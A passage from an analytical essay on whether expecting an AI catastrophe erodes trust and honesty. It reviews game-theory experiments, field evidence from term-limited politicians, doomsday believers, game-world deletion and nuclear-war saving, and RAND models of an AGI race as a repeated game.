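Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with undergraduates at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the temptation to defect was either mild or strong. To summarise how risky it is to start by cooperating, they compare two simple strategies, always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. If p is the chance that the partner is a cooperator of this kind and H the number of rounds, cooperating earns pH − (1 − p)ℓ and always defecting earns p(1 + g). Here g is the extra gain from betraying a cooperator and ℓ the loss from being betrayed, both measured against the gain from mutual cooperation. The two strategies do equally well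 when

p = ℓ/((H − 1) + ℓ − g)

The table gives this break-even confidence for each version of the game, along with how often the students cooperated.

| Temptation and length | Confidence needed to start cooperating | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Strong, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
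| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Players need the same confidence in a partner in the two middle rows, and students cooperated in the first round at statistically indistinguishable rates, although one game was twice as long as the other. If people cooperated in long games because they couldn't follow the long chain of reasoning, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. Embrey and colleagues conclude that a longer game helps mainly because it offers more rounds of mutual gain for the same risk of one betrayal. A short future can therefore discourage trust even among people who never reason backwards. In the mild game, halving the number of rounds raises the confidence a player needs in a partner from 19% to 41%.

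The threshold did move earlier with experience. In the mild eight-round game, excluding games where cooperation failed in the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues used a model of how each student learned to project play over a thousand games. They projected that first-round cooperation would fall below 10% in three of the four versions but stay above 80% in the mild eight-round game, where it would still be slowly declining.

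*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) tested such projections over a longer period. In the study, 94 online workers played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, and then the shift stopped. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, 36 of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, and from the second day on they earned less than everyone else. Most of the others settled on defecting somewhere in the last four rounds. Most players therefore exploited the known ending, but the minority who kept cooperating made it worthwhile for them to cooperate until near the end. The temptation to defect was fairly mild, so the result may not hold in games where it is stronger.

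Groups may sustain cooperation less well than individuals. Kagel and McGee, whose work Embrey and colleagues review in their appendix, had teams of two choose their moves together. Teams defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unravelled faster, because they tried to guess when their opponents would defect and do so one round earlier. Companies and governments also decide in groups, though usually much larger ones than these laboratory pairs. By contrast, Friedman and Oprea found that cooperation rose sharply when players could react to each other at any moment instead of in fixed rounds, because a betrayer could gain only briefly.

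### A believer and a sceptic

Beliefs about AI rarely imply a last round that everybody knows. A forecaster who spreads the probability of catastrophe over several years faces something closer to a random end, so the previous condition on the continuation probability applies. People also disagree about the dates. Salmi's model comes closest to this situation, but her partners agree on how likely the various dates are, and each is right about their own date. A believer in imminent catastrophe and a sceptic don't agree on those probabilities, and at least one of them is wrong.

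Suppose the two deal monthly, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The believer is certain that the world will end after month 24. The sceptic expects their dealings to continue indefinitely, has no idea what the believer thinks, and will cooperate until betrayed. If both were believers and knew this about each other, backward induction would lead them to defect every month and earn 24 points each. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the sceptic won't defect in month 24 unless he has already defected. The believer's best plan is to cooperate for 23 months and defect in the last, which earns him 74 points. Defecting a month earlier would earn him 72, and defecting from the first month would earn him 28. Under his best plan, the sceptic gets 69 points, only 3 fewer than if he had cooperated throughout.

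A little doubt in the believer's mind removes his reason for even that final betrayal. Suppose he is 99% sure of the catastrophe, and that otherwise he and the sceptic would go on dealing for another 216 months. Defecting in month 24 gains him 2 points, but if the world survives he loses 2 points in each later month, or 432 in all. His expected loss is 1% of 432, or about 4.3 points, which is more than he gains. He would have to be over 99.5% sure of the catastrophe for defecting to make sense.

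Small, regular dealings are the safest. The sceptic's ignorance becomes dangerous when she leaves something valuable within the believer's reach. In the earlier example of the remaining-months rule, the price of betrayal was $1,200,000 for someone who expected no catastrophe and $131,000 for someone 99% sure of one at month 24. A sceptic who assumes the first figure might let the believer control $500,000 without supervision because she doesn't see the temptation. Bets on the end of the world also depend on disagreement about the date, but in a bet each side knows what the other believes.

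The incentive to cooperate also depends on how the stakes change over time. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) studies a prisoner's dilemma played twice, with a fixed total at stake and the split between rounds varied. Its model predicts that moving more of the total into the second round makes people cooperate more in the first, as an investment, but that beyond a certain point mutual cooperation in the first round is increasingly followed by betrayal in the second. The experiment confirmed that players earn most when the larger share comes second. If the money and influence in AI grow as powerful systems approach, a calculating believer has more reason to be reliable now, but partners should treat that reliability as weaker evidence of how the believer will act when the stakes are highest.

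### When the forecast is public

Now suppose the sceptic learns that her partner expects the world to end after month 24. She still thinks he is wrong, but she expects a selfish person with his belief to defect in month 24, so she protects herself by defecting then too. If she also assumes that the relationship will be over after that, she gains 2 points by defecting in month 23. He can foresee this and defect in month 22. His date now works as a last round for both of them, although she does not believe in it. How far the unravelling goes depends on how much each knows about the other's knowledge. They might lose a month or two of cooperation after a private remark, but a public forecast that both know the other has read comes much closer to common knowledge, so cooperation could unravel further.

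Unlike a second believer, the sceptic expects a month 25, so she can plan to resume cooperation once the date has passed and the believer has apologised, provided that she has kept her side of the bargain until then. This gives her future cooperation to protect in month 23, so the endgame reasoning undoes cooperation for only one month. She can also limit her loss in that month by lending him nothing and paying only on delivery.

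Much also depends on whether the sceptic thinks the believer would cheat a partner because of his forecast. If she has enough doubt about this, even a selfish believer will act honestly at first. With the payoffs used here and month 24 as the last round, the formula of Kreps and colleagues guarantees this if she puts the chance that he is a reciprocator above 27%. If the two deal weekly, so that 104 rounds remain, 6% is enough. If her estimate is about 40%, the share of resilient cooperators that Mao and colleagues found, the formula guarantees his cooperation for the first seven of 24 monthly rounds. The true number is probably higher because the bound is loose.

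But her estimate falls to zero once she sees him do something no reciprocator would do. Sceptics who don't know the believer may judge him by others who share his views, so one believer's fraud can lower their estimate for all believers.

A selfish person who expects a catastrophe soon therefore has a reason to hide his forecast, since secrecy preserves the trust he means to exploit. An honest person who states the same forecast openly may lose some trust immediately, without having done anything wrong. Groups that exist to warn the public about AI have to publish the belief that gives partners a reason to doubt them. They can offset that doubt only with evidence about their character or with arrangements that would hold them to their word.

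Two believers with different dates fall between these cases. Suppose one expects the end after month 24 and the other after month 60. If each knows the other's date, month 24 becomes the effective last round, because the second believer can foresee the first one's defection as easily as a sceptic could. If they keep their dates to themselves, each can reasonably expect the other to have longer to go. They are then close to the position of Salmi's partners, who work together until one of them is about to leave.

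## What people have done when an end was near

Laboratory players risk only small sums in a last round, but sellers, politicians and followers of a doomsday preacher have faced real or expected endings with their livelihoods, public money or savings at stake. Behavior outside the laboratory is harder to interpret because people were not randomly assigned to these endings and researchers have measured different things.

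Endgame reasoning predicts that people who expect a catastrophe will become both more impatient and more dishonest, but the two need separate evidence. Impatient people give less weight to later payoffs, and so may save less, stop studying or abandon a long project, while dishonest people deceive or steal. A fall in saving shows that an expected end shrinks the value of later payoffs (premise 2 of the argument). It can't show that nothing else keeps people honest (premise 4), because people who spend their pensions wrong nobody and so have no law to fear and little reason for guilt, whereas people who cheat a partner usually have reason to fear the law and feel guilty. Cooperation needs separate evidence too, since people may stop doing their part out of selfishness or because they have lost interest.

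### Sellers and politicians on their way out

Buyers on the auction site eBay post comments about sellers for later buyers to read. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed sellers' histories and found that a first negative comment turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a weekly decline of 8%. A seller with a clean record therefore has a lot to lose by disappointing a customer. Later negative comments did much less damage and arrived 25% faster than the first, perhaps because sellers take less care once they have less reputation to protect.

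Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers received more negative comments than their lifetime average just before they left the site. Endgame reasoning predicts this of sellers who plan to quit, but some may have quit because of the complaints, since sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Others may have neglected their customers because they were ill or had found a new job. Negative comments can follow a late parcel as well as a fraud, so they measure the quality of a seller's service and only indirectly the seller's honesty.

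Term limits avoid part of this problem, because the law sets the date a politician must leave, regardless of performance. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not. They found that when Democratic governors could not run again, taxes, spending and other policies changed and state income fell. In a 1993 working paper, they also reported that minimum wages and workers' compensation rules changed, and that the Democratic party appeared to lose support at the polls after a Democrat's last term. Voters seem to have held the party responsible because they could no longer vote against the governor.

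These results show that politicians act differently when they have no election ahead, but not that they become less honest. A governor who raises taxes in a last term may be betraying voters' trust or finally doing what he thinks is right. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that term limits can benefit voters. In their model, a term limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their real views to win re-election. Politicians then choose policies closer to their own preferences, which Smart and Sturm call "truthful" behaviour, and voters can more easily remove those they disagree with.

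Besley and Case reported in 2003 that the difference in taxes and spending between the two groups of governors had also gradually disappeared. Selection may have hidden some of the effect. Governors in a last term have usually won re-election, so they may be more capable than newcomers, and that could make up for their weaker incentive.

Brazilian mayors provide much better evidence on honesty. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of local governments to measure how much public money mayors had misappropriated. Mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not. They found a larger gap where people had less access to information and where the courts were less likely to punish corruption.

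Mayors in their last term have usually been in office longer, so they may have had more time to learn how to steal. But the gap between them and mayors seeking re-election is larger where courts are weak, which suggests that incentives explain at least part of it. When one check on dishonesty disappears, the others matter more, so the approaching end makes less difference where they are strong. Most of the theft also wasn't caused by being in a last term, since mayors who wanted to be re-elected stole too.

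### A doomsday with a date

An outgoing mayor can enjoy stolen money for decades, but people who expect the world to end soon cannot. In May 2011, economists found a group who expected the end to begin within days. Harold Camping, an elderly Christian broadcaster in California, had announced that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May and that everyone else would suffer on earth until its destruction on 21 October. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

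In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers really believed this. On two Sundays before the date, they set up a table outside his Bible study group and offered participants a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted end of the world. For comparison, they made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, whose church also expects Christ to return soon but refuses to name a date.

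Each participant stated the smallest later payment they would accept in place of the $5. The researchers then drew a random amount up to $500. If it was at least the participant's minimum, the participant got that amount four weeks later. Otherwise, they got $5 on the spot. Nobody could gain by misstating their minimum, because it affected only which payment they received, not the amount of the later one. Someone who does not care about the delay will ask for $5 if certain that the world will go on, $10 if they see a 50% chance of the end, and $25 if they see an 80% chance.

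The 29 Adventists wanted a median of $7 and an average of about $20. Of Camping's 23 followers, one wanted $200 and the rest wanted at least $500. Using the Adventists' median as a measure of ordinary impatience, Augenblick and colleagues calculate that the followers were at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. The researchers also varied the chance that a participant's choice would count for real money, from 6% to 50%. This made no difference, so the followers seem to have been sincere.

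The sample was small, about half of those approached declined to take part after reading the consent form, and the payments were modest. But the gap between the groups is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. As far as anyone can tell, Camping's followers distrusted the researchers no more than the Adventists did, so they probably weren't just afraid that the later cheque would bounce.

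Under the remaining-months rule, Camping's followers should have had almost nothing to lose by betraying someone's trust, because they were among the few people who expected to have almost no time left. In the experiment, they gave almost no weight to money paid after the date. Some told the researchers that they were making decisions accordingly, and journalists reported believers spending their savings and winding down businesses. All of this is evidence of impatience, but the experiment gave nobody a chance to cheat. A test of honesty might have measured whether followers would borrow money that fell due in June.

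Augenblick and colleagues also read 1,538 messages that believers posted on an online forum in the month before the date and the month after. In the last days, most of the messages were about faith and hope, or were goodbyes to other members. The messages do not suggest that morals were breaking down, but friendly messages to fellow believers are weak evidence of how people treated outsiders.

Even if the followers had been scrupulously honest, they would be a poor guide to people without their religion. A follower who believed that God would judge everyone on 21 May had a strong reason not to steal on the 20th, because the judgment would matter much more than the ordinary consequences it replaced. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no such reason to behave well.

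When 21 May passed without incident, many believers moved the date. A few hours after the predicted start, the forum's moderator wrote a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem, and others agreed. Once that time had passed, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving. The revisions continued until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. The Millerites, an American movement that expected Judgment Day in 1843, also revised their forecast. A large faction moved the date to March 1844, and some of its leaders later settled on 1874, 1878 and 1881. Believers may still expect the end to come soon after a forecast fails, so a person who cheats because of one forecast may be tempted again by the next.

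The Adventists may be more informative about people with uncertain forecasts. On average, they put the chance of Judgment Day coming within their lifetimes at about 40%, yet their median answer was close to what people without such beliefs give in laboratory studies. This is expected, because a 40% chance spread evenly over 40 years comes to about 0.1% a month, which would raise the payment needed for a four-week wait by less than a cent.

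### A world about to be deleted

Unlike Camping's followers, who were mistaken about the end, players testing the online game ArcheAge knew that their world would end. The Korean company XLGames ran the test from December 2011 to February 2012, then deleted every character and everything the players had collected. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did. The title refers to a saying attributed to Martin Luther, that he would still plant his apple tree if he knew the world would end tomorrow.

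As the end approached, the players largely stopped completing quests and building up their characters, which mostly pay off later. The share of their wealth that they spent was fairly steady from the fourth week on, and may even have fallen slightly at the end, although Kang and colleagues had expected them to spend their virtual money before it became worthless. The researchers suggest that players had already bought what they wanted because goods take time to enjoy.

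Players may kill each other's characters, but the rules treat killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalize it. Murders were common early in the test, then fell relative to permitted kills and rose again in the last third. The rise may partly reflect fewer permitted kills, since fighting between players declined after the fifth week. In the last two weeks, only 334 players committed a murder, which is 0.4% of everyone who took part but a larger share of those still playing. The researchers sorted these players into four groups by how they played and found that one group had become much more murderous towards the end, while others had been killing all along.

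Kang and colleagues compared players who stayed until the deletion with those who quit earlier. Both groups had a last day on which the game's penalties no longer mattered to them. For each player who had logged in on at least five days, the researchers identified the actions that player did far more or far less than usual on the last day. They then ranked the actions by how reliably they increased.

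| Action | Rank among players who stayed to the end | Rank among players who left early |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving mail | 1 | 2 |
| Sending mail | 2 | 1 |
| Making items | 4 | 5 |
| Creating a party (a small group that plays together) | 10 | Not in the top ten |
| Deleting a character | Not in the top ten | 3 |
| Killing other players | 48 | 6 |

Players who stayed until the end sent more messages, exchanged more items and formed more groups. Their conversations in the public group and guild channels were as cheerful as before or slightly more so. Killing was a typical last act only for players who left before the end. A simple version of endgame reasoning predicts the same behaviour from both kinds of player, because neither would face consequences the next day.

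Kang and colleagues think that players who quit had lost interest in the game, and with it their sense of responsibility to other players, while those who stayed were loyal to the game. This seems plausible, but the players chose whether to stay, so the comparison can't show that sharing an ending makes people kinder. Those who stayed may have been friendlier from the start. They may also have expected to play together again, since XLGames held another closed test and an open one before it launched the game, and that would have given them a reason to keep each other's trust.

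The study measures impatience well and cooperation fairly well. It hardly measures honesty, since killing a character breaks a social norm without deceiving anyone. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody really dies in a game, and that some players may have got used to deletions during the three earlier tests.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People who feared nuclear war were closer to people with short timelines, because the catastrophe had no date and most of them thought it possible but not certain. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat shortens the future people plan for, which makes them less willing to put off spending to invest. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving in the United States after the Second World War. In an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation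 and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), every test had pointed to a large effect on private saving, but Slemrod did not regard the results as conclusive. His caution was sensible, because the threat of war rose and fell alongside many other things that affect saving, such as inflation and military spending.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* uses Gallup surveys from 1981 to 1984 in 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After adjusting for other influences on saving, it estimates that a 10 percent increase in the share of people who think a world war is likely is associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That is a very large effect for one survey question, and with only 20 countries, a few unusual countries could account for much of it. Countries where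 more people fear war may also differ in ways the adjustments missed.

The best evidence comes from surveys of individuals. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* uses telephone surveys from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for economic circumstances and psychological characteristics. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because gloomy people both fear war more and save less, but it doesn't prove that fear caused the difference.

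These studies' findings are consistent with one another and with premise 2, but the studies measure only patience. None tested whether people who feared nuclear war were also more likely to evade taxes, break contracts or deceive their employers. Under the remaining-months rule, anyone who saves less because they expect a shorter future should also be willing to betray others for a smaller gain. Whether they would do so depends on their conscience and on the law, which savings data don't measure.

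### After disasters and wars

People often help one another in real disasters. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, a study of cooperation before and after Covid-19, reviews earlier research which found that people who had lived through a tsunami were more trusting five years later, and that evacuees from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 still cooperated substantially in experimental games. Researchers who interviewed and observed people affected by Katrina found that helping others was by far the most common response, although the media had reported widespread antisocial behaviour. A meta-analysis of 16 papers on war found that people who had suffered more from violence behaved more generously in games.

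This counts against the popular idea that people become savages as soon as order collapses. It is less relevant to endgame reasoning because the researchers measured behaviour after the event, when survivors of a flood or a war still have a future and usually need their neighbours more than before. The review also warns against generalising too quickly from one kind of disaster to another, since disease, unlike floods and wars, makes it dangerous to get close to others.

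### How far the evidence applies to an AI catastrophe

The strongest evidence that an approaching end makes people less honest comes from mayors who were about to leave office, not from people expecting a catastrophe. Among people who expect an AI catastrophe, the comparison with mayors fits those who want influence better than those who want money, because there would be little time to spend the money. A campaigner who exaggerates a danger to win a vote next month benefits well before the end, and one who expects a transformation in which no one can hold them to account is in much the same position as the mayors.

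Camping's followers show how completely a certain, dated end can change people's choices, but few people are that certain of an AI catastrophe. Suppose someone would normally want $7 in four weeks to give up $5 now. If they see a 20% chance of catastrophe within two years, with the same risk each month, the chance that it comes in the next month is just under 1%, and they should want about $7.07. At a 90% chance, they should want about $7.70. People with short timelines should therefore choose almost normally in an experiment like this one, even if their beliefs are sincere.

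Decisions about the distant future are much more sensitive to the expectation of catastrophe. A person who sees a 90% chance of catastrophe within two years has little reason to pay into a pension, and the nuclear studies suggest that even less extreme fears reduce saving. The blog post *Biblical advice for people with short AI timelines* describes friends and acquaintances who expect AI to transform or destroy the world within 20 or 30 years. It compares them to early Christians who gave up their jobs and sold their property because they expected Christ to return in their lifetimes. The apostle Paul had to tell some of them to go back to work. The post is one person's impression of a social circle, and it describes the problem in both groups as impatience. It recommends telling the truth and following ordinary morality, but doesn't accuse anyone of failing to do so.

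The evidence gives some support to the prediction that people who expect a shared catastrophe will invest less in their own distant future. It gives almost none to the prediction that they will lie or steal, because none of these studies measured honesty among people who thought everyone's future was about to end. The nearest comparison is the ArcheAge players who stayed to the end, most of whom treated one another no worse. But they had nothing important to gain by behaving badly, and a researcher or campaigner who thinks a lie could help save the world would be far more tempted.

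The players, the savers and Camping's followers also had little or no power to prevent the end they expected. AI safety actors are trying to prevent the catastrophe they expect, and most of them need other people's help to do it.

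## When the catastrophe can be averted, trust is worth more

In the earlier models, nothing the players do affects when the world ends. If they can avert the catastrophe, they have more reason to keep trust, because a betrayer may lose the future as well as a partner.

Suppose two partners play a prisoner's dilemma each month, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both know that the world will end after month 24. Backward induction leads them to defect every month. Now suppose that if both cooperate in all 24 months, the world will survive and they will keep playing for another 216. Defecting in month 24 still gains a player 2 points, but it forfeits 216 months of cooperation worth 648 points. Each therefore has reason to cooperate in month 24 if the other has done so until then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

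This works only if each player expects the other to cooperate. If your partner has already defected, the world will end whatever you do, so you do best to defect too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning one in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Trust determines which of the two outcomes the players reach, so it is valuable before the end because it helps to prevent the catastrophe.

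Cooperation can also be the better choice if it only improves the odds of averting the catastrophe. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.4 after any round in which someone defects. If cooperating made no difference to that chance, selfish players would defect, since 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. But if mutual cooperation raises the chance to 0.9, a player can expect 30 points from lasting cooperation and about 5.7 from betrayal. Cooperation would still be the better choice if it raised the chance only to 0.48.

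### Do reputational costs grow with the stakes?

In the forum debate after FTX collapsed, one participant disputed the claim that classical utilitarianism and short timelines together condone crime. The participant argued that utilitarians have good reason to obey ordinary rules against lying and stealing, because breaking them ruins a person's reputation and with it their ability to do good later. If the future is far more valuable than people thought, a fraud could do more good, but a ruined reputation would also do more harm. The reply was that short timelines make getting caught less likely.

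A little algebra shows how much the argument proves. Let V be the value of averting the catastrophe and g the amount by which a lie directly raises the chance of averting it. Let t be the amount by which the liar's credibility would raise that chance if it stayed intact, and s the share of that contribution the liar should expect to lose through exposure. The lie gains g × V and costs s × t × V, so it helps avert the catastrophe only if

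g > s × t

V drops out because higher stakes multiply the gain and the loss equally. So the objector is right that an enormous future does not by itself justify fraud, but it does not make honesty more attractive either. Deterrents that stay the same size, such as a prison sentence or a guilty conscience, matter less as V grows. If g is larger than s × t, higher stakes therefore give a person who cares only about consequences less reason to hold back.

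Suppose a campaign group could get a law passed by inventing evidence, and that the law would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The group's credibility, if it survives, will lower the chance by another 5 points over the next 24 months. At a 3% monthly chance of discovery, the group should expect to lose about 30% of that contribution, or 1.5 points, so the lie does more harm than good. At a 1% monthly chance, the expected loss is about 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point gained from the law.

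The lie would look worse if governments repealed the law once they learned that the evidence was false, which would lower g. It would also look worse if the group's credibility mattered most near the end, when officials have to decide quickly whom to believe. If all 5 points depended on the last six months, a 3% monthly chance of discovery would reduce them by more than 40%. The public might also stop believing other groups that give the same warning. Anyone who wants to avert the catastrophe should count that loss in full, but a group that thinks only of its own reputation will leave it out.

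The argument is strongest when averting the catastrophe requires other people to believe a warning, rely on a result or keep a joint agreement. It fails if one secret act would be enough. For example, an engineer who could permanently remove the danger by deleting a file would need nobody's trust afterwards, so t would be zero. Few ways of averting an AI catastrophe are like this, because other companies or governments could build the same system later.

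It also fails for someone who thinks nothing can help. For them, g and t are both zero, so trust is worth only what it brings them in the time left, as in the remaining-months rule. They have more reason to cheat for private gain than someone who sees an equally large danger but believes people can avert it.

### Groups that must cooperate or lose their savings

Economists and biologists have studied avertable catastrophes by putting a group's money at risk. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Players kept whatever they had left if the fund reached €120, and otherwise risked losing all of it.

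To reach the target, players had to pay an average of €20 each. The table compares what a player would keep if everyone paid that amount with what a player could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
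| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated most when the danger was greatest. A higher chance of catastrophe made cooperation more worthwhile because the players could prevent the loss, whereas under the remaining-months rule it makes betrayal more tempting. Still, half of the groups facing a 90% risk failed, most narrowly. Each player had an incentive to let the others pay, and none could be sure the others would. In a mathematical model of such games, Santos and Pacheco (2011) similarly found that cooperation dies out when there is no risk of collective loss and becomes easier to achieve as the risk rises.

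Unlike the students, people worried about AI don't know the deadline. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated the 90% version without mentioning climate change, and more than 65% of their groups succeeded. They told other groups that the game would last ten rounds on average but could end after any round from the eighth on. In a more uncertain version, it could end after any round from the sixth on. The less certain the deadline, the more players gave in the first five rounds. Groups did about as well as before when the uncertainty was mild, but less well when it was high.

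Players in the successful groups with uncertain deadlines tended to give more after the others had given more. An unknown deadline can therefore encourage people to act early and reciprocate, but it also led more players to give well above or below their fair share.

None of these players could make a promise, so the results show how people cooperate but little about honesty. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players make pledges and checked whether they kept them. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, and everyone knew the pledges were not binding.

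If everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys none saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss, so it is in the player's own interest to keep the pledge. In some groups, a spinning wheel chose the threshold after the purchases, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. An extra chip then lowered the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. Including the usual €0.05, a chip that cost €1 returned up to €0.20 to its buyer and up to €2 to the group of ten, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran versions in which players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

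| What players knew | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Players who bought fewer than they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 147 | 151 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 144 | 156 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 158 | 77 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 80 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more chips than those who did, but bought about half as many. In the follow-up questionnaire, players who knew the threshold said they trusted one another more because they could see the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy. Fear of a shared loss kept almost everyone to their word, but only where breaking it would have hurt the person who broke it. Trust was still fragile, and in each of the two groups that knew the threshold and failed, a single player bought far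 fewer chips than promised.

The 82% figure is a reason not to rely on people's integrity. But a non-binding pledge to strangers, with a few euros at stake, is a weaker commitment than most promises between colleagues, and some players may have meant their pledges as opening bids.

Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, reached a similar result in theory. If governments know where the threshold is, and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them. If the net benefit is smaller or the threshold is uncertain, cooperation usually falls short. AI looks more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system, or how careless its developers, would have to be to cause a catastrophe, so each developer can tell itself that its next step is probably safe.

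Experiments in which groups share a renewable resource, such as a fish stock, give mixed results. In *Potential disasters can turn the tragedy into success*, Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016) found that the threat of a sudden collapse in the resource's growth led groups to communicate more effectively and commit more firmly to cooperating. But when Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015) set the chance of a collapse at 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%, the probability made no difference to whether groups overused the resource. Groups facing a high or certain risk agreed on a common plan more readily at the start, and groups with a common plan were more likely to avoid the collapse.

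### The race to AGI as a repeated game

Whether fear of AI can support cooperation between governments depends on how they weigh its dangers against the benefit of developing it first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries and assumes that one or the other will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

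A country that accelerates while the other holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where holding back is best for each as long as the other does too. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain is then 20, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 30.

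*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", its name for a coordination game. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. The paper argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman think c is large, but a government that thinks the danger is small would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

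Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round. AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p, which ends the game. Otherwise, each country earns an interim return and play continues. The countries agree to hold back, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Write C for the interim return when both hold back, D for the return when both accelerate, and F for what a country earns by accelerating alone. After rearranging, the agreement holds if

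c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition for sustaining the agreement becomes c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). Breaking the agreement improves a country's chance of being first only if AGI arrives in that same round, since the rival will accelerate from the next. But both countries then keep accelerating, so both are certain to bear c whenever AGI comes. With a gain of 20 and a c of 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but over repeated rounds the countries can sustain the agreement if the chance of AGI in each round is below one half.

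If accelerating brings in income before AGI arrives, the agreement can be harder to keep when AGI is further away, because the countries give up more rounds of that income by holding back. Suppose each country earns 1 more per round when both accelerate than when both hold back, and accelerating alone pays the same as accelerating together. With the other numbers unchanged, the agreement holds if the chance of AGI is 20% a round and fails if it is 10%. Faster development already brings AI companies revenue, so long timelines may not help unless caution also pays in the meantime.

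The model leaves out some worries about racing. It assumes that AGI arrives at the same rate whether or not the countries accelerate, that they have no option of never building it, and that they agree on how large its benefits and dangers are. Abraham and colleagues stress that the countries need ways to verify each other's conduct, since in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI.

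### Does the race have more than one round?

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) disputes the idea that countries in an AGI race will have further rounds in which to punish a betrayal. Countries that overfish can see the stock shrinking and can respond each year. As the damage grows, overfishing gains them less, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. The post argues that in the most pessimistic models of an AGI race, whoever gets there first keeps the lead for good. Rivals can't easily see one another's progress, and using AI does not reduce the prize, so the prisoner's dilemma is permanent.

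According to the post, the strongest objection to its own view is that winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If both sides believed this, they would expect to gain less from betrayal, and the game would become more like a coordination game. But unlike the effect of a shrinking fish stock, this change depends on evidence and persuasion.

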